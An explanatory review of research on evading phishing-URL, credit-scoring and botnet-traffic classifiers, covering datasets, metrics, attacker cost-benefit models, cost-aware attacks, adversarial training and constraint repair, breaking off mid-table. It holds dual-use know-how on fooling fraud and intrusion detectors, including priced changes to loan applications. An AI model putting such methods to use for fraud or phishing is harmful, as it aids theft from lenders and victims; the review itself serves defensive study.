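# Evasion of phishing URL, credit-scoring and botnet traffic classifiers

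## How do these classifiers decide, and what does it mean to evade one?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, using a rule derived from past cases with known outcomes. Banks use classifiers to estimate which borrowers will default. Browser makers and mail providers use them to block phishing pages, which imitate trusted sites to collect passwords and card numbers. Network operators use them to find botnets, which are groups of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. Some of the people behind these cases would gain from a different verdict, and they control part of the classifier's input. Evasion means altering that input after the classifier has been trained, so that it returns the verdict the attacker wants.

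These classifiers read tabular data, in which each row is one case and each column is a feature, a measured property with its own meaning and unit. Much of the research on evasion concerns images, where an attacker can change thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see. An attacker can't hide changes to a table in this way. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives the example of a loan file in which changing one column from "employed" to "unemployed" makes the file describe a different sort of applicant.

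### From object to row

A short script can turn the toy web address `https://login.example/verify?id=7` into numbers: total length 33, hostname (`login.example`) length 13, dots 1, slashes 3, question marks 1, equals signs 1, and a 0 in the column that records whether the hostname is a bare IP address. Each number is included because someone suspected it was linked to fraud. Long addresses, for instance, can push the real domain out of view.

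A working phishing detector can use dozens of features. Hannousse and Yahiouche (2020), in *Towards Benchmark Datasets for Machine Learning Based Website Phishing Detection*, chose 87 after going through recent reviews of the field. Their dataset description, *Web page phishing detection* (Hannousse and Yahiouche, 2021), divides these into 56 features from the text of the address, 24 from the content of the page and 7 from outside services, which include the page's rank and whether its domain appears in domain name system (DNS) records. In Hannousse and Yahiouche's tests, the features from outside services were best at separating phishing pages from legitimate ones, and the page-content features were less effective.

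A loan file is already almost a row of numbers. A request for 10,000 dollars over 36 months at 1% a month fills three columns, and the ordinary annuity formula uses those three to give a fourth, the monthly instalment of about 332 dollars. Answers in words have to be converted to numbers. If the form asks whether the applicant rents, owns or has a mortgage, the lender can replace the answer with three columns, one containing a 1 and the other two a 0 (one-hot encoding).

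Network traffic classifiers usually start from flows. A flow summarizes one connection by its two addresses, its ports (numbered channels that separate web traffic from mail, for example), its duration, and the number of packets and bytes sent in each direction. Each row of a model's input can describe a single flow or add up many flows, with separate totals for each port. The best-known botnet data in this literature use rows that add up many flows.

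### From row to verdict

The model maps the row to a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the case is to belong to the critical class, the class an attacker wants to escape (phishing, likely default, botnet). A threshold then turns the score into a verdict. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, write the rule as

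H(x) = 1 if h(x) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise,

where x is the row, h(x) the score, t the threshold and H(x) the verdict, with 1 standing for the critical class. The bank or security team chooses t. A lower threshold catches more fraud and also stops more honest customers.

Many of these models consist of decision trees. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each to a single column, and outputs a number. In a boosted ensemble, the training program adds trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees, and the final score depends on the sum of their outputs. Suppose a toy phishing model has three trees with one test each. The first adds 0.4 if the address is longer than 30 characters and subtracts 0.6 otherwise. The second adds 0.8 if the page has a low rank and subtracts 0.9 otherwise. The third adds 0.7 if the hostname contains a hyphen and subtracts 0.5 otherwise.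 For the toy address above, on a low-ranked page, the outputs sum to 0.4 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.7. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which maps any sum s to a value between 0 and 1, turns this into a score of 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the model classifies the address as phishing.

Boosted trees are still used alongside neural networks mainly because the networks have not clearly outperformed them on tabular data. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared five neural networks with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. It measured AUC, the chance that a random critical-class row gets a higher score than a random row from the other class. On phishing URLs, XGBoost reached 0.993 and the best network 0.986; on loans, XGBoost reached 0.723 and the best network 0.722; on botnet traffic, the best network led by 0.996 to 0.994. The paper fairly describes the two families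 as "on par", but a tie gives a bank little reason to replace a tree model it already runs. The comparison leaves out more recent networks such as TabPFN.

Neural networks have difficulty with tabular data. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) repeats four explanations from a survey by Vadim Borisov and colleagues: poor training data, irregular dependencies between columns, sensitivity to how the data are prepared, and a few columns that matter far more than the rest. Financial firms also want models that their staff can explain. Simonetto and colleagues (2021) cite this in favour of random forests, which average the predictions of many separately trained decision trees. This argument is stronger for a single tree than for a forest, and their own credit forest had 125 trees.

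### What counts as evasion

If the owner of the toy phishing page drops `?id=7` from the address, the length falls from 33 to 28. The first tree now subtracts 0.6, so the sum becomes −0.3 and the score 0.43. The classifier now labels the page legitimate, though it still steals passwords. The deletion also changes the question mark and equals sign columns. An attacker who edited only the length column would create a row that no address can produce.

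The formal definition has a condition for each of these points. Starting from a row x, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

H(x + δ) ≠ H(x), ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and x + δ satisfies every constraint.

The first condition is that the classifier's verdict flips. The second sets a perturbation budget, ε, the largest total change allowed. Most of the studies here rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1 and measure the change by L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) sets ε to 0.5 on all its datasets. An attacker could reach that limit by moving one feature across half its range, or four features across a quarter of theirs. The third condition excludes impossible rows by requiring each row to satisfy the constraints. A constraint is a rule that every real record obeys, such as a hostname being no longer than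 its URL.

Researchers took the budget from work on images, where a picture of a cat still shows a cat after a small enough change, so its true label stays the same. In tabular data, distance is a poor guide to whether the true label has changed or whether a human reviewer would notice anything. Simonetto and colleagues concede in *Tabular Bench* that nobody has checked the rival distance measures against human judgment, and they use L2 because it is established.

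Evasion is a change to the input that changes a classifier's decision but not the correct label. Changing a phishing page's URL to get it past a classifier is evasion, because the page is still a phishing page. A borrower who actually pays off a card before applying for credit also changes the classifier's input, but may have become a better risk too, so it would be strange to call that an attack. The numerical definition above doesn't distinguish these cases because it assumes that the original label still applies.

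Evasion also differs from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model itself comes out wrong.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals, including its parameters, and can calculate how changing each column would raise or lower the score. Dyrmishi and colleagues call this the worst case for the defender. Black-box access means the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or nothing at all. They place grey-box access between the two, where the attacker has, for example, the training data or the model's general design but not its parameters.

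Black-box attackers have two main methods. If they can see the system's output, they can submit a row, check the result, adjust the row and submit it again. A score reveals more than a yes or no, because it shows whether the last change helped. If they can't see the output, they can train a substitute model on similar data, find rows that it misclassifies and submit them in the hope that the target misclassifies them too.

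In their 2023 paper, Simonetto and colleagues vary the attacker's knowledge of the model, access to the training data and knowledge of the domain, meaning the rules that tie the columns together. This gives ten scenarios, ranging from an attacker who has the model, the data and the rules to one who has only some data of the same general kind. They treat domain knowledge separately because a lender typically computes further columns from an application before the row reaches the model, and the applicant may not know that these columns exist. The deployed system they describe quarantines any row that breaks a rule and sends the attacker a rejection.

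Few borrowers will see a lender's model parameters. A model that fails a white-box test, in which the attacker knows those parameters, may therefore still resist evasion by an applicant who learns only whether the loan was approved. A model that passes a strong white-box test deserves more trust.

### The three datasets

Three public datasets recur in this research. The counts below are those in *Tabular Bench*.

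| | URL | LCLD | CTU-13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row describes | a web address | a loan | traffic summed over many connections |
| Rows | 11,430 | 1,220,092 | 198,128 |
| Features | 63 | 28 | 756 |
| Constraints | 14 | 9 | 360 |
| Critical class | phishing | default | botnet |
| Share of critical class | 50% | 20% | 0.7% |

Hannousse and Yahiouche compiled the URL data in May 2020. For the legitimate half, they followed links to collect 12 addresses from each of the 500 most popular domains in the Alexa ranking, and added addresses that an earlier team had gathered through the search engine Yandex. The phishing half comes from PhishTank and OpenPhish, two public lists of reported phishing pages. Hannousse and Yahiouche removed dead links and kept at most 12 addresses per domain. Many of the legitimate addresses therefore belong to very popular sites, which probably makes a feature like page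 rank look more useful than it would be on ordinary traffic.

Several papers by Thibault Simonetto and colleagues in Luxembourg, including *Tabular Bench*, describe these data under the heading "ISCX-URL2016", the name of a different, older collection. This appears to be a mistake, because the same passages cite Hannousse and Yahiouche and give 5,715 legitimate and 5,715 malicious addresses, which add up to the 11,430 rows of the 2020 data. The group uses 63 features instead of 87. It probably left out the 24 that describe page content, since the 56 address features and 7 from outside services add up to 63.

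LCLD derives from the loan records of Lending Club, an American online lender. *Tabular Bench* describes LCLD's label in two conflicting ways. The main text refers to accepted and rejected credit requests and lists "reject loan request" as the output to flip. According to the appendix, every row is a loan that Lending Club approved, labelled 0 if the borrower repaid in full and 1 if the lender charged the loan off (wrote it off as a loss). The appendix must be right, because it explains how the label was made from the loan's final status. "Rejected" is shorthand for what a lender would do with a high score. The dataset contains no rejected applicants, so a model trained on this data has learned only from people who had already passed one screening.

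The raw file has 151 columns. The paper drops those that were empty for more than 30% of loans and those whose content nobody could have known on the day of the request. A column of the second kind, such as one recording money recovered after a default, would reveal the outcome, and the paper warns that many versions of the dataset in circulation have this fault. It treats 19 features under Lending Club's own control as immutable. The appendix counts 47 input features and 10 constraints, while the main text counts 28 and 9. One-hot encoding would account for the extra features, but the extra constraint has no obvious explanation. Default is hard to predict from the remaining columns. An AUC of 0.72 means that when a borrower who will default is paired with one who will repay, the one who will default gets the higher score about 72 times in 100.

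CTU-13 contains legitimate and botnet traffic from the campus network of the Czech Technical University in Prague. These studies use a version made by Alesia Chernikova and Alina Oprea, who added up packets, bytes and durations for each of a list of common ports, so a row has 756 columns and does not correspond to any single connection. An attacker can change 432 of the columns. Only 0.74% of the rows are botnet traffic, so results on this dataset are based on few cases. Simonetto and colleagues had 389 botnet rows to attack in their 2021 experiments.

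### Counting errors

Recall is the share of critical-class cases that the classifier catches. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common the critical class is, so it can't be calculated from these two rates alone.

Suppose 100,000 flows pass through a detector and 740 belong to a botnet, the same proportion as in CTU-13. With a recall of 95.3%, the detector catches about 705 of them and misses 35. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 993 of the 99,260 benign flows. Its precision, the share of its 1,698 alarms that are real, is therefore about 42%.

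The recall in this example was measured on CTU-13 for TabTransformer, one of the five networks in *Tabular Bench*. The 1% false-alarm rate is an assumption, and a pessimistic one for this model. Its precision on the test data was 98.2%, which would mean about 13 false alarms in the example instead of 993. That lower rate might not hold on another organisation's network.

Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is nearly useless at these proportions. A program that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.3% of the time. One network in *Tabular Bench* behaved almost this way, with 99.3% accuracy and 0.2% recall on CTU-13.

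The same effect is hidden in the URL results because the data are balanced. TabTransformer has 94.3% precision and 93.7% recall on these data, which together imply a false-positive rate of nearly 6%. If one address in a hundred were phishing, only about one alarm in seven would be correct.

For rare classes, then, a useful summary has to include precision. A precision-recall curve plots precision at each level of recall as the threshold is lowered, and PR-AUC is the area under that curve. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random one scores roughly the share of the critical class, which is 0.007 for CTU-13, whereas its ordinary AUC would be 0.5 on any dataset. Ordinary AUC can be high even when most alarms are false. Another network in *Tabular Bench* had an AUC of 0.994 on CTU-13 but a precision of 33.8%. A higher threshold might have removed some of the false alarms, but the AUC alone does not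 reveal the problem.

All of these figures measure performance without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share of cases still classified correctly after a given attack. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues attack only critical-class rows that the model had classified correctly. If an attack produces a row that breaks a constraint, the attack fails and the original row still counts as correct. Rows that the model had already misclassified count as errors. Before any attack, they list 95.3% for TabTransformer on CTU-13, the same as its recall. Robust accuracy in these studies is therefore, in practice, recall under attack.

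Some papers report an attack success rate instead of robust accuracy, and it is easy to make mistakes when converting between the two. Suppose a model catches 940 of 1,000 phishing addresses and an attack gets 600 of those 940 past it. Robust accuracy is 34%, because the model still catches 340 of the 1,000, while the attack success rate is 64%, or 600 of 940. As Dyrmishi and colleagues point out, the two add up to 100% only when both exclude the cases the model got wrong before the attack.

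Robust accuracy is measured against one attack with one budget, and a better attack may lower it. It also ignores false alarms, because it doesn't count legitimate rows, which nobody attacks. A model that flagged everything would therefore have a robust accuracy of 100%.

### Origins of the problem

Research on evading classifiers began with spam, before neural networks made the problem famous. Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, objected that standard learning methods assume the data do not react to the classifier, while spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filter. They modelled this as a game in which the spammer looks for the best disguise for a message, given the drawbacks of each change, and the filter's designer then looks for the best filter against that disguise. They assumed the spammer knew the filter completely. Daniel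 Lowd and Christopher Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought this unrealistic and asked how much an attacker could learn by sending messages and seeing which ones arrived. For linear classifiers, which score a message by a weighted sum of its features, they gave efficient procedures for finding a message that passes and stays close to what the spammer wanted to send, and tested them on real spam data.

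## What does an attacker gain, and what does each change cost?

A phisher, a loan fraudster and a botnet operator all want a classifier to pass a record it would otherwise flag, but they work under very different conditions. The phisher can replace a blocked page within minutes. The fraudster needs only one approval but gets few attempts. The botnet operator needs the same infected machines to go undetected day after day.

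### The phisher

Many phishers rent their tools, and some of these tools include features for evading detection. EvilTokens, a phishing service that Microsoft and its partners disrupted in September 2026, charged $1,500 to join plus a recurring $500 subscription, according to a Microsoft lawyer quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft disrupts EvilTokens phishing service that gave criminals access to 12,000 inboxes* (2026). Subscribers could pay further monthly fees for extras, including an "Antibot redirector", ITPro's *Microsoft takes down ‘EvilTokens’ hacker service that used AI* reports. A similar service, Forg365, costs $400 a month or $3,800 a year. It shows a harmless page to anyone who connects through a virtual private network, according to The Hacker News' *Forg365 PhaaS Targets Microsoft 365 with Device Code and AitM Session Theft* (2026).

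Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, traced about $1.1 million in revenue through the EvilTokens operator's wallets, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Microsoft Dismantles EvilTokens, an AI-Powered Phishing Service Tied to 12,000 Compromised Inboxes*. Dividing that by 12,000 inboxes gives a rough estimate of what subscribers paid the service per compromised inbox, about $92. The payments start in October 2025, four months before the first known advertisement for EvilTokens, so some of the money may have come from other sales.

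Sending the messages is much cheaper. RedVDS rented out virtual machines for $24 a month, according to Euronews' *Global police operation disrupts AI-powered cybercrime subscription behind $40 million losses* (2026). In one month, Microsoft (2026) counted more than 2,600 of these machines, which sent Microsoft customers an average of one million phishing messages a day. If all the machines ran for the whole month, the rent came to about $62,000 for 30 million messages, or a fifth of a cent per message. At that price, a phisher can afford to have nearly all the messages blocked or flagged, as Microsoft did with most of these.

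Pages are also cheap to replace. Outsider Enterprise, another phishing service, used over a million URLs (Fadilpašić, 2026, *FBI takes out huge AI-powered phishing service using over a million URLs*). Its kit generated 700 new pages after a disruption led by Google (Mascellino, 2026, *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages*). Some pages cost nothing to host. KnowBe4's *The Unbearable Lightness of Phishing Pages* quotes researchers at the security company Kaspersky, who found that criminals use a hosting provider's free trial and then start again with a new page.

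A phishing page doesn't have to last long. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, a study of phishing traffic, the first and last victims' visits were 21 hours apart on average, and anti-phishing organisations detected the attack about nine hours after the first visit. *7 Days Later* followed 286,237 phishing URLs after detection and found a median lifespan of 5.46 hours. The mean was 54 hours because a minority of sites survived much longer. Sites whose appearance changed more than 100 times had a median lifespan of 17 days, compared with 1.93 hours for those that barely changed. But a site that survives longer also has more time to change, so these figures don't show that redesigning a page keeps it online.

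Some features are harder or more expensive to alter than others. Removing `?id=7` from the toy address in the previous section is free. Removing a hyphen from the hostname can mean registering another domain for a few dollars. Earning a good page rank takes time and real visitors, although a phisher can use a site that already has one. Computer Crime Research Center reports that EvilTokens redirected victims through trusted hosting services to get past email filters. Victims then entered a code on Microsoft's real sign-in page, so a URL classifier could have caught only the earlier links.

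Phishers find out quickly when a block takes effect, because visits and stolen credentials stop arriving. The heaviest known penalties have fallen on the people who run the services phishers subscribe to. London police arrested two men over EvilTokens, and both are now on bail. SecurityBrief US mentions the arrest of the developer of RaccoonO365, another phishing tool. RedVDS has lost more than 95% of its infrastructure since January 2026, according to Technology Record's *Microsoft leads global coalition in coordinated attack against Tycoon 2FA*. A subscriber whose page goes down loses a few hours' work and perhaps the subscription.

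### The borrower and the loan fraudster

A borrower who means to repay gains much less from a false application than a fraudster who doesn't. With the earlier toy loan of $10,000 over 36 months, the fraudster gains the full $10,000. If the borrower's only alternative is a lender charging 2% a month instead of 1%, approval saves the borrower about $60 a month, or $2,170 over the life of the loan.

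*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) gives the most detailed estimates of what it costs to change a loan application. It prices changes to features in HomeCredit, a public dataset of about 300,000 home-loan applicants, using hypothetical scenarios and some darknet prices.

| Change to the application | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
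| Hour or weekday of the application, email field | $0.10 |
| Phone details | $10 |
| Car or property ownership, occupation, type of housing | $100 |
| Education, family status, children | $1,000 |
| Each extra dollar of income | $1 |
| Outside credit score, moved halfway to the maximum | $10,000 |

The $100 group covers documents that an applicant can change temporarily, for example by transferring a car to a friend and back. The last row is based on credit piggybacking, in which someone with a good credit record shares it for a fee. Each purchase halves the distance to a perfect score of 1, so going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95. If one purchase costs C, moving a score from x to x′ costs C log₂[(1 − x)/(1 − x′)].

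Some of these prices are little more than placeholders, as the authors partly acknowledge. The price for income is the least convincing, because lying about income costs almost nothing if the lender doesn't check. If the lender does check, an applicant who moves borrowed money through an account to pass can usually return most of it.

Credit applicants get few tries because each application takes time and leaves a record under a name, which the lender can compare with later applications. The lender answers yes or no, although a refused applicant in the United States is entitled to the main reasons. A false statement can lead to prosecution, and an applicant who used a real name and address is easy to find. Using a stolen identity lowers that risk.

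### The botnet operator

A botnet's payoff is roughly the daily value of a machine multiplied by the number of machines and the days they stay infected and connected. RedVDS's price of $24 a month for a rented server is a loose upper limit on a machine's value for jobs the server could do equally well. An infected home computer may be worth more because its traffic comes from a household IP address.

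Changing the traffic reduces the botnet's output. Extra packets take up bandwidth that the botnet could have used for its real work, and a machine that sends spam at half speed to look normal earns about half as much. The operator pays to develop the change only once. To use invented numbers, a software update that costs $5,000 to develop and reaches 10,000 machines costs 50 cents per machine.

The botnet operator's main disadvantage is that each bot is inspected many times. Suppose each phishing page has a 5% chance of getting past a filter. If the outcomes are independent, a phisher who puts up 50 pages has a 92% chance that at least one gets through. On the same assumption, a bot with a 99% chance of passing inspection on any given day has only a 40% chance of passing for 90 days in a row. A detector that catches 1% of bots a day could therefore do serious damage to a botnet, even though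 that detection rate would be almost useless against the phisher.

A botnet operator also gets poor feedback, because when a machine stops reporting, the operator can't easily tell whether a detector found it or its owner switched it off. The operator usually loses one machine per discovery, but analysts who examine that machine may find the server that controls the rest.

### Gain minus cost

All three attackers face the same kind of decision. Let x be the original record, F(x) the set of changed records the attacker could actually produce, g(x′) the gain if the changed record x′ gets through, and c(x, x′) the cost of the change. The attacker's problem is to

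maximise g(x′) − c(x, x′) over x′ in F(x), subject to H(x′) = 0,

where H(x′) = 0 means that the classifier accepts the record. If the best available value is negative, the attacker does better to leave the record alone.

Suppose a fraudster asks a lender for a $10,000 loan and a $100 instalment purchase, and intends to repay neither. The model gives both requests a score of 0.60 and rejects anything at 0.50 or above. The fraudster can make three changes, and their effects on the score add up. All the numbers in this example are invented.

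| Change | Cost | Reduction in score | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| B | $120 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| C | $1,000 | 0.20 | 0.3 |

Change A alone isn't enough to get approval. The cheapest change that works is B, which lowers the score to 0.48. After paying for B, the fraudster makes $9,880 on the large loan but loses $20 on the small purchase, so a rational fraudster would buy B only for the large loan.

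A distance budget of 0.5 gives a different answer, because it rules out B and allows C. A robustness test with this budget would count both requests as vulnerable, even though nobody would spend $1,000 to steal $100, and would miss the change the fraudster is most likely to make. A different limit wouldn't solve this, because distance doesn't measure price or gain.

Plain L2 distance matches an attacker's costs even less well when features are categorical. After one-hot encoding, changing any category sets one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the L2 distance is always √2. But in Kireev and colleagues' prices for card fraud, a different device type costs $0.10 and a different type of payment card costs $20. L2 distance is also the same in both directions, whereas raising a credit score is much harder than lowering it.

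A fixed budget in dollars accounts for the cost of each change but still does not account for the gain. With a budget of $200 per record, the fraudster would alter both requests and lose $20 on the small one. With a budget of $100, the fraudster would alter neither and give up $9,880.

Kireev and colleagues suggest including penalties in the same calculation by subtracting the expected loss from being caught. If the fraudster has a probability p of being caught, and then loses the loan and a further L, the expected profit is (1 − p)g − c − pL. With p at 5% and L at $150,000, change B still earns an expected $1,880 on the large loan. With p at 7%, it loses $1,320. A lender can therefore make such a change unprofitable by catching slightly more fraudsters afterwards, even if its classifier is no harder to fool.

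### Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso's attack

Early spam research modeled the attacker's costs. Kireev and colleagues argue that researchers largely replaced these costs with mathematical distances after the discovery of adversarial examples in images. They reintroduce costs and define two attackers. A cost-bounded attacker has the same budget ε for every record and accepts any evasion whose cost c(x, x′) is at most ε. A utility-bounded attacker accepts an evasion only if its profit, the gain g(x′) minus the cost c(x, x′), is at least a chosen margin τ. If editing the record doesn't change the gain, the second rule is equivalent to giving each record its own budget, ε(x) = g(x) − τ. Strategic classification, which studies people who adapt to a decision rule, also weighs gain against cost but typically sets the gain to +1 or −1.

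They don't require a changed record to keep its true label, so anything the attacker can produce within the budget counts as a threat. That is reasonable for measuring whether attacks are profitable, but it also counts a borrower who really pays off a card before applying as a threat.

Their search treats the possible records as points in a graph, with a line between any two records that differ in one feature. Each line carries the price of that change, and the prices add up. Continuous features take values on a grid, which makes the search faster but can miss a cheap solution between two grid points. From the current record v, the algorithm looks at each affordable one-feature change t and picks the one with the largest

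[h(v) − h(t)] / c(v, t),

the reduction in the critical-class score per dollar. It repeats this until a record gets through or the options run out. In the toy example it would buy A first, at 0.003 per dollar, and then B, for a total of $130 instead of $120. The authors call the method Universal Greedy.

Universal Greedy usually overspends only slightly. On TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, its solutions cost 3% more on average than the cheapest ones, found with a slower exhaustive method. Over all models, the median solution was as cheap as possible, but the average cost was 1.8 times the minimum, and a few solutions cost more than 100 times the minimum. Universal Greedy also succeeded more often and at lower cost than a version of projected gradient descent, the standard attack on image classifiers.

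The attacker in these tests can submit any record and see its exact score, thousands of times for free. A criminal with a copy of the model could do the same. But Dyrmishi and colleagues note that real systems may limit the rate of queries or detect unusual ones.

### What the attacks earned

Besides HomeCredit, the experiments used IEEECIS, which contains about 600,000 card transactions, and TwitterBot, which describes more than 3,400 Twitter accounts run by people or by automated programs. These programs are unrelated to botnets of infected computers. The models tested were logistic regression, boosted trees and TabNet.

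On IEEECIS, the attacker can change the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the card type for $20, and gains the transaction amount. With a budget of $10, the attack succeeded 45% of the time, averaged over the three models. That budget doesn't cover changing the card type, so these evasions cost at most $0.30 each at the paper's prices. A $30 budget raised the success rate to 57%, and requiring the attack to at least break even left it at 56%.

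The paper also reports a 68% success rate with no cost limit, which is hard to reconcile with its prices. All three changes together cost $20.30, so a $30 limit shouldn't rule out any combination of them. Wider versions of the same search, also without a limit, reached only about 56%, so the 68% figure is probably an artefact.

The effect of gain is clearer on TwitterBot. With no limit on cost, 87% of attacks succeeded, but only 22% did when the attacker had to break even. Most of the accounts that could evade the detector were worth less than the changes would cost. An account's gain was set equal to its number of followers, in effect a dollar per follower, and a different valuation would change the 22% figure.

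The average profit per attack on IEEECIS ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model. TabNet was the most profitable target, and evasion succeeded for nearly all its test records. Attacks on logistic regression succeeded at least 50 percentage points less often, but that model was right only 62% of the time before any attack.

On HomeCredit, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000. This figure is of little use for judging ordinary borrowers, because it includes the whole loan as gain. Spending even $10,000 to improve a credit score is minor by comparison, so the attacker's profit depends almost entirely on the size of the loan.

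The attack model treats the changeable features as independent, but some of those in HomeCredit depend on each other. Three columns record whether an applicant's registered and home cities differ, whether the registered and work cities differ, and whether the home and work cities differ. If the first two answers are no, the third must also be no, so an attack that changes only the third to yes, at a cost of $100, produces an applicant who can't exist.

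### A defence that uses the same prices

The matching defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on manipulated records with their true labels. At each step, the training program looks for a change within the budget that makes the model's error as large as possible, and then adjusts the model to reduce that error. Against a utility-bounded attacker, each record gets its own budget,

ε(x) = max(g(x) − τ, 0).

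With τ at zero, the toy model would train against changes that cost the attacker up to $10,000 on the large loan and up to $100 on the small purchase. Lowering τ increases these budgets and makes the defence stricter.

Universal Greedy is too slow to run on thousands of records at every training step, so training uses an approximation. It lets a categorical feature change by fractions and assigns each change the lowest cost of any option for that feature. The approximate cost is never higher than the real one, so the training region contains every change the attacker can afford, along with some that no attacker could make.

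The paper compares its result with a very simple defence that removes every feature the attacker can change. On TwitterBot, this reduced accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, leaving almost no room for a more complex defence to do better. On IEEECIS, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5%. On HomeCredit, where the attacker can change 28 of the 33 features, it fell from 68.0% to 55.6%, not far above the 50.1% of random guessing.

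Utility-bounded training worked well on IEEECIS, where attacks succeeded only if the attacker would accept less profit than the margin used in training. On HomeCredit, training with a margin of $1 million cut the success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy. Training with one fixed budget did much worse there, barely reducing the profits of utility-bounded attackers. When the training budget was $4,000, they earned more than they did against the undefended model. Training with a fixed budget uses the model's limited capacity on small and large loans alike.

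Utility-bounded training also worked about as well against cost-bounded attackers, so the authors recommend it to a defender who doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect. The evidence is weaker when attackers can choose the size of the fraud. When the attacker could raise or lower the transaction amount in a further test on IEEECIS, training still helped, but stricter margins no longer gave consistently better protection, probably because the method assumes a fixed gain.

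The defence also needs a model whose error changes smoothly with its inputs, which excludes the boosted trees that many banks use. Its cost estimates must be no higher than the attacker's real costs. They don't have to be exact, because a model that resists attacks at a low estimate also resists them at higher real costs. The $20 for a payment card was a darknet price from around 2022, and if cards become cheaper, a defender who trains a model on the old price will underestimate what an attacker can afford.

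## What makes a manipulated record possible in the real world?

A manipulated record is possible only if its numbers obey the rules that every real case obeys and someone could make the web page, loan application or network traffic they describe. An attack program can put any number in any column, so most of the records it could write describe nothing real.

### Four kinds of constraint

An immutability constraint fixes a feature the attacker cannot change. A bound sets the lowest or highest value a feature can take. A type constraint limits a feature to one kind of value, such as a whole number or a category from a list. A relation links two or more features.

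| Constraint | Phishing URL | Loan | Botnet traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immutability | Page rank, during a short attack | The applicant's credit-bureau record | 324 of the 756 columns in CTU-13 |
| Bound | The number of dots is at least 0 | The amount is more than 0 | The number of connections can't fall below its original value |
| Type | The column for a bare IP address holds 0 or 1 | Exactly one of the columns for rent, own and mortgage holds a 1 | The number of packets is whole |
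| Relation | The hostname is no longer than the URL | The instalment follows from the amount, rate and term | Ten packets carry at most 15,000 bytes |

The relations in the table come from lists that Simonetto and colleagues drew up for their attacks. Of their 360 botnet relations, 326 are linear, which means they use only sums and fixed multiples of the features. Only 3 of their 10 loan relations are linear, and the instalment formula is not one of them. Half of the 14 URL relations are if-then rules. For instance, an address that contains "http" must also contain a slash.

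Some rules, like the one about hostnames, are facts about the world, and others are researchers' choices. The loan bounds are the lowest and highest values in the training data for each of the 47 columns, so a genuine applicant who earns more than anyone in those data would count as impossible. A rule that is too strict can make a model look safer than it is, and a missing rule can make it look less safe, as with the HomeCredit applicants whose three answers about their cities contradicted each other. Whether a feature can be changed also depends on time and money, so the table lists page rank as fixed only during a short attack.

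Researchers can write relations between columns only if they know what the columns mean, which rules out most public data. *TabularBench* (2024) looked for open, real-world datasets with two classes and relations that were either stated or easy to infer, and found five.

### Repairing a loan row

For a loan of L dollars at a monthly rate r over t months, the instalment is

I = L × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1).

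At 12% a year, the monthly rate r is 0.01. Over 36 months, (1.01)^36 is about 1.4308, so each dollar borrowed adds about 3.32 cents to the monthly instalment, and the instalment on a $10,000 loan is $332.14.

Suppose an attack program lowers the amount to $9,000 because the model gives smaller loans a better score. The instalment then has to fall to $298.93. A row that keeps the old instalment of $332.14 is invalid, because a $9,000 loan with that instalment would have an interest rate of about 19.5% a year, while the rate column still shows 12%. The lender's software can detect the mismatch with one line of arithmetic.

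Repair means resetting the dependent features so that the row satisfies its constraints again. Here the program overwrites the instalment with $298.93. If another column gives the instalment as a share of income, the program has to update that column next. For an applicant who earns $4,000 a month, the share falls from 8.3% to 7.5%. A real lender might also quote a different rate for a smaller loan, which the formula can't predict.

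Repair can undo an attack. If the program had improved the score by cutting only the instalment, to $200, repair would put it back to $332.14 and the score would return to its old value. Simonetto and colleagues ran into this problem with projected gradient descent, which got all 389 botnet rows past their neural network but broke at least one rule in every row. They then used a mathematical solver to change every row into a nearby valid one, and the network caught all of the repaired rows.

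### Filtering afterwards or repairing during the attack

A program can instead repair the row after every step, so that it starts each search for the next change from a repaired row. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much difference this makes on four public datasets and three kinds of model: a neural network with two hidden layers, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the scores of those two and a logistic regression.

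The main attack, CAPGD, is a version of PGD adapted to tables. It needs a model whose score changes smoothly, so the main comparison covers only the neural network. CAPGD takes ten steps and can change each column's value by at most 0.1, measured in standard deviations for numerical columns. If loan amounts had a standard deviation of $9,000, the attack could change an amount by up to $900.

Zeng and colleagues ran the same attack in four ways:

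- **Unconstrained:** the attack ignores the rules, and every altered row counts.
- **Filtering:** the attack ignores the rules, and a checker then discards the invalid rows.
- **Repair:** after each step, the program resets the instalment (on LCLD) or the one-hot columns (on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov).
- **Repair with a mask:** the program also freezes every column that the attacker supposedly can't change, such as credit-bureau records.

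A flip is a row whose verdict changes, and a valid flip also satisfies every rule in the checker. The counts below are averages over three runs.

| Dataset | PR-AUC before attack | PR-AUC, unconstrained | Valid flips, filtering | Valid flips, repair | Valid flips, repair with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
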